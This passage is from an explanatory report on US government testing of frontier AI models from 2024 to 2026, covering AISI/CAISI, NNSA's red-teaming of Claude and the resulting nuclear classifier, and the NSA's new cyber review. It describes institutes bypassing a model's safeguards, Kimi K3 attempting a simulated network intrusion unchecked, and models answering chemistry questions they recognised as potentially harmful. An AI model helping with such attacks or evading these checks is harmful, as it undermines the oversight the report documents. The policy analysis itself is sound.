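AISI and its British and Singaporean counterparts also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. Meta had already released the model, and the institutes aimed to try out a joint testing process "rather than to produce novel test results," as NIST put it.

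The published tests covered cyber operations, biology and AI development, but not everything on the memorandum's list. They left out chemistry and included no separate test of whether a model could carry out malicious behavior autonomously, although the models worked through the hacking challenges largely without human help.

### Draft guidance for developers

AISI was also writing voluntary guidance for companies on running their own tests. It published the first draft of its guidance on misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024 and the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the following January.

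The January draft asked developers to anticipate how someone might misuse a model and plan for it. It also asked them to protect the model from unauthorized access, measure the risk of misuse, and reduce that risk before deployment. After deployment, they were to watch for misuse, respond to it, and publish how they were managing the risk. AISI was concerned with *marginal* risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. For example, a model that repeats a textbook on a dangerous subject adds little risk.

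The January draft does not list its changes from the July one, but one clear difference is that it cites the October 2024 memorandum as a basis for the guidance. It also has long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, the main dangers that Biden had assigned to AISI. Another section advises cloud providers, app stores and others who handle a model after or alongside its developer. AISI was still asking for public comments on this draft when Biden left office, so developers had no final version.

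AISI acknowledged in the draft that companies might lack the expertise to judge some risks because governments and specialists closely guard the relevant information. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, where a company needs the government's help.

### NNSA's work with Anthropic

NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, before AISI had any agreement with Anthropic. It later red-teamed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. NNSA's specialists looked for ways people could use the models to help develop weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the work took place in a top secret environment, and that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in one before.

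Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so the public doesn't know whether Claude gave any dangerous answers, how NNSA scored them, or whether the newer model was worse. Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, months before Axios reported on the pilot, so the pilot was not purely a check before release.

The work did lead to a safeguard. On 21 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with NNSA and DOE's laboratories. A classifier is an AI system that sorts content into categories, much as a spam filter sorts e-mail, and this one separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. In Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the company described how they built it:

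1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models for a year.
2. NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of warning signs, at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, so that it did not have to show the government its users' conversations.
5. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic used the feedback to improve it.

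The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. The misses were 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the test prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been harmful, whereas real users rarely ask about nuclear weapons at all. The validation used just over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, so only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless nuclear conversations would still have about a 45 percent chance of raising no false alarms on 80 prompts.

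The classifier produced some false alarms once Anthropic applied it to a share of real conversations. It flagged some that only discussed Middle East news, but a second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist, considered Anthropic's promise "security theater," according to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. She argued that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection is serious, and NNSA may well have answered it with its tests, but the answer is not public. Her argument is weaker if a model can help by explaining and combining public information, which requires no secrets.

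### DOE's testbeds and the NSA

DOE's other testing is harder to assess. On 30 October 2024, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) stated that DOE had expanded its testbeds and evaluation tools and had "already used" them to test models' risk to nuclear security. DOE had offered to share information with NIST about its supercomputers and, for staff with clearances, its classified cloud systems. Neither the White House nor DOE named the models or gave results in these announcements.

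DOE's plans for chemical and biological risks were at an earlier stage. When it announced its agreement with NIST, also on 30 October, it listed developing classified tests for these risks as a focus of the partnership. The announcement, the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), reports no completed tests.

The only public record of the NSA's part in model testing before January 2025 seems to be in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Experts from the NSA and CISA read records of the models' attempts at Cybench and advised AISI on how realistic the challenges were and how the models might perform on real hacking work. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and DHS helped with the biology tests, according to the same report. AISI had set up the TRAINS Taskforce to encourage this kind of cooperation,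 but here the agencies were helping with an unclassified AISI test. The NSA may have run classified tests of its own. In August 2026, an NSA official still did not disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, Defense One (2026) reported.

### Whether any result changed a release

There is no public evidence that a government test delayed, limited or altered the release of a model in this period. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, published with the upgraded Claude, mentions the joint testing. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) also mentions it but leaves out the institutes' results. Neither company announced a change in response to the results.

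Either company may have privately fixed problems after seeing the findings. But Anthropic released Claude with safeguards that both institutes had bypassed, and neither institute publicly objected. The best-documented effect of government testing on a product is the nuclear classifier, which Anthropic announced seven months after Biden left office.

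## What happened to the design after January 2025?

Trump took over a testing system built from presidential orders and voluntary agreements. Congress had never established AISI in law, so he could change almost every part of the system on his own. By June 2026 he had canceled Biden's order and memorandum and given the NSA a leading role in cyber testing. AISI continued under new names and kept testing unreleased models.

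### The 2024 bills to establish AISI

In 2024 each house of Congress had a bill to make AISI permanent. The Senate's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act came from Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican. MeriTalk lists two more Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, among the bill's sponsors. The House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act put the head of NIST in charge of establishing the institute. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) notes that the Senate bill gave that job to "the Director" without defining the term. Elsewhere in the bill, the word meant the director of the National Science Foundation.

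A statute would have given AISI a legal purpose and made it harder to abolish, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order alone, but repealing a law takes a vote of both houses. It would not have guaranteed funding, which Congress votes on separately, or given AISI any power over companies. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the bill put AISI under a title that began "Voluntary AI Standards."

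After Trump's election victory, supporters hoped to attach the measure to the annual defense bill, which Congress rarely fails to pass. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that Republicans were the most optimistic about its chances. But a few Republican senators held out, including Ted Cruz, the incoming chairman of the Commerce Committee. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that Cruz considered such bills an extension of the Democrats' regulatory approach. The defense bill passed on 18 December without the measure. Its AI provisions mostly set up pilot programs for the military's own use of AI, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024).

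Cruz's objection fits the 2024 text poorly, because an institute that runs voluntary tests doesn't regulate anyone. But a permanent institute could later acquire regulatory powers. In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would give AISI's successor the power to license and oversee the organizations that audit AI models, according to Transformer.

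### The end of the order and the memorandum

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. That ended the companies' duty to report and the order's instructions to NIST and DOE, but it did not abolish AISI, which the order did not mention. The October 2024 memorandum lasted until 5 June 2026, when Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

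All the testing deadlines in the October 2024 memorandum passed while it was still in force. There seems to be no public record of whether the agencies met them. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But NIST did not date them, so it's unclear from the total whether AISI tested two unreleased models by 22 April 2025. Because the work at DOE and the NSA was classified, it might have left little public record even if it had gone to plan.

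NSPM-11 is mainly about getting AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster. Trump did not address it to the Commerce Secretary, and its public text gives Commerce no part in testing. It also drops the instructions for DOE to test models for nuclear risk and set up a chemical and biological pilot, though DOE may still be doing this work. A classified annex was due by 3 September 2026 and could contain testing duties missing from the public text.

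The NSA's AI Security Center kept a role, but one closer to its original purpose of protecting AI systems. NSPM-11 gave the NSA and other agencies 120 days to develop partnerships, through the center, with companies that wanted help securing their technology. That help could include threat intelligence, staff vetting and joint red-teaming. One threat named in NSPM-11 is "malicious distillation," in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. The NSA also had to help write standard methods for testing AI, mainly to check whether the government's own systems were reliable and controllable.

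The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dismissed Biden's memorandum as "an outdated document that burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates." In NSPM-11, Trump added that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and made agencies dependent on single vendors. These complaints concern how the government buys and uses AI, and NSPM-11 gives no separate reason for dropping the tests of commercial models for weapons risks. Its critics also concentrated on the government's use of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies had received little guidance on protecting Americans' rights.

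### From AISI to CAISSI

Kelly left AISI in February 2025, and on 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called CAISI "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science." CAISI kept testing models, although observers had expected it to turn from making AI safer to speeding it up, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

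Lutnick also kept the institute as industry's primary government contact for testing commercial AI, the role Biden had given it. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the new duty of studying Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of CAISI director after four days. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer reported that the White House had intervened, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Earlier that year the administration had labeled the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose."

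Chris Fall, who had run DOE's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. Commerce confirmed Fall's resignation three months later, on 20 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and there was still no permanent head in early November.

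By late October the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

The center's regular funding has not grown since fiscal 2024, when NIST found $10 million for AISI. It still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June 2026, would establish the center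 in law and raise its funding to $20 million.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become more closely involved, and that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings the technology industry dislikes. Others think the connection could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

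### The agreements of 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. According to NIST, developers often supply models with their safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can measure the models' underlying abilities. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. CAISI had completed 40 or more evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

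CAISI was also still convening the TRAINS Taskforce in May 2026. Experts from other agencies regularly used it to give feedback on evaluations, and they could take part in the testing. NIST did not say which agencies were still members or whether the taskforce had run its own tests. A month later, NSPM-11 removed the requirement for other agencies to send the institute their test results within 30 days, so any sharing is now either voluntary or required by orders that aren't public.

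By 11 May, Commerce had removed the announcement of the new agreements from its website without explanation (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The agreements seem to have continued, since Reuters still described CAISI in July as testing unreleased models from the leading laboratories.

In June the government showed that it could block a model without a new testing law. Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted them about two weeks later. CAISI seems to have tested the model involved days before it went offline. But Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence on the decision, which senior officials and business leaders fought over.

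Transformer noted that Anthropic's safety documentation for Mythos and Fable, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI was doing similar work, though. According to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, Anthropic said the center's researchers had tested the company's safeguards.

### The halt in published reports

Also in June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. It came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes it.

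Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker, but this doesn't justify withholding everything. In 2024 the American and British institutes published their general scores, while the British institute kept its biology results private.

On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science office to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible." He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. In his letter, included in full in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that public findings help outside researchers and had already made businesses aware of security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

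The halt was partial. On 23 July 2026, the British and American institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

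Three weeks later, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick about reports that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for such research (Khanna, 2026).

Some results now reach the public through a company. In October, Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership it had formed with AISI in February 2025. It has 600 questions on chemistry, a topic that the government chose and that AISI's published tests in 2024 had not covered. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best scored roughly 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark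 through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

Trump signed the new executive order, number 14409, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary review for developers. They had to consult the Commerce Secretary, who would act through NIST's director. An early draft did not mention NIST in that role, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

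The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out how the review should work:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director makes that decision, using a classified threshold.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
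3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners can then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day review.

| | October 2024 memorandum | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyber, nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological, autonomy | Cyber |
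| Who leads | AISI (unclassified), NSA and DOE (classified) | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| NIST's part | Main contact with developers, through AISI | Consulted on the benchmarks and review |
| Time for testing | No fixed period before release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Developer's participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Trump's stated aim was to deal with new security risks without "overly burdensome regulation," and the order explicitly rules out using this process to create a mandatory license for new models. As in 2024, the NSA was a reasonable choice because of its experience with cyberattacks. But people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort."

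A White House official said the agencies finished the framework by its 1 August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Breaking Defense argued that companies could not opt out of NSA oversight, because the agency had to assess models' hacking abilities whether or not their developers joined the review. That is mostly true of released models, which the NSA can test like any other user, but the agency needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one.

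The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary review could miss dangers if major developers stayed out, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. It added that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract hackers. The order provided no new money.

Other critics objected to the NSA's control of the process. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that an intelligence agency would make the final decision instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the government can catch its mistakes. It called for federally funded research centers, such as MIT's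 Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors, and for NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

Those centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. But many work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The proposal would still add a second technical opinion. It would not address biological or nuclear risks, which the order leaves out.

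Some House members have discussed moving the center to Energy, Defense or State because Commerce focuses on economic growth. But the three leading proposals on frontier AI before Congress would each create a regulator at Commerce, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December 2026.
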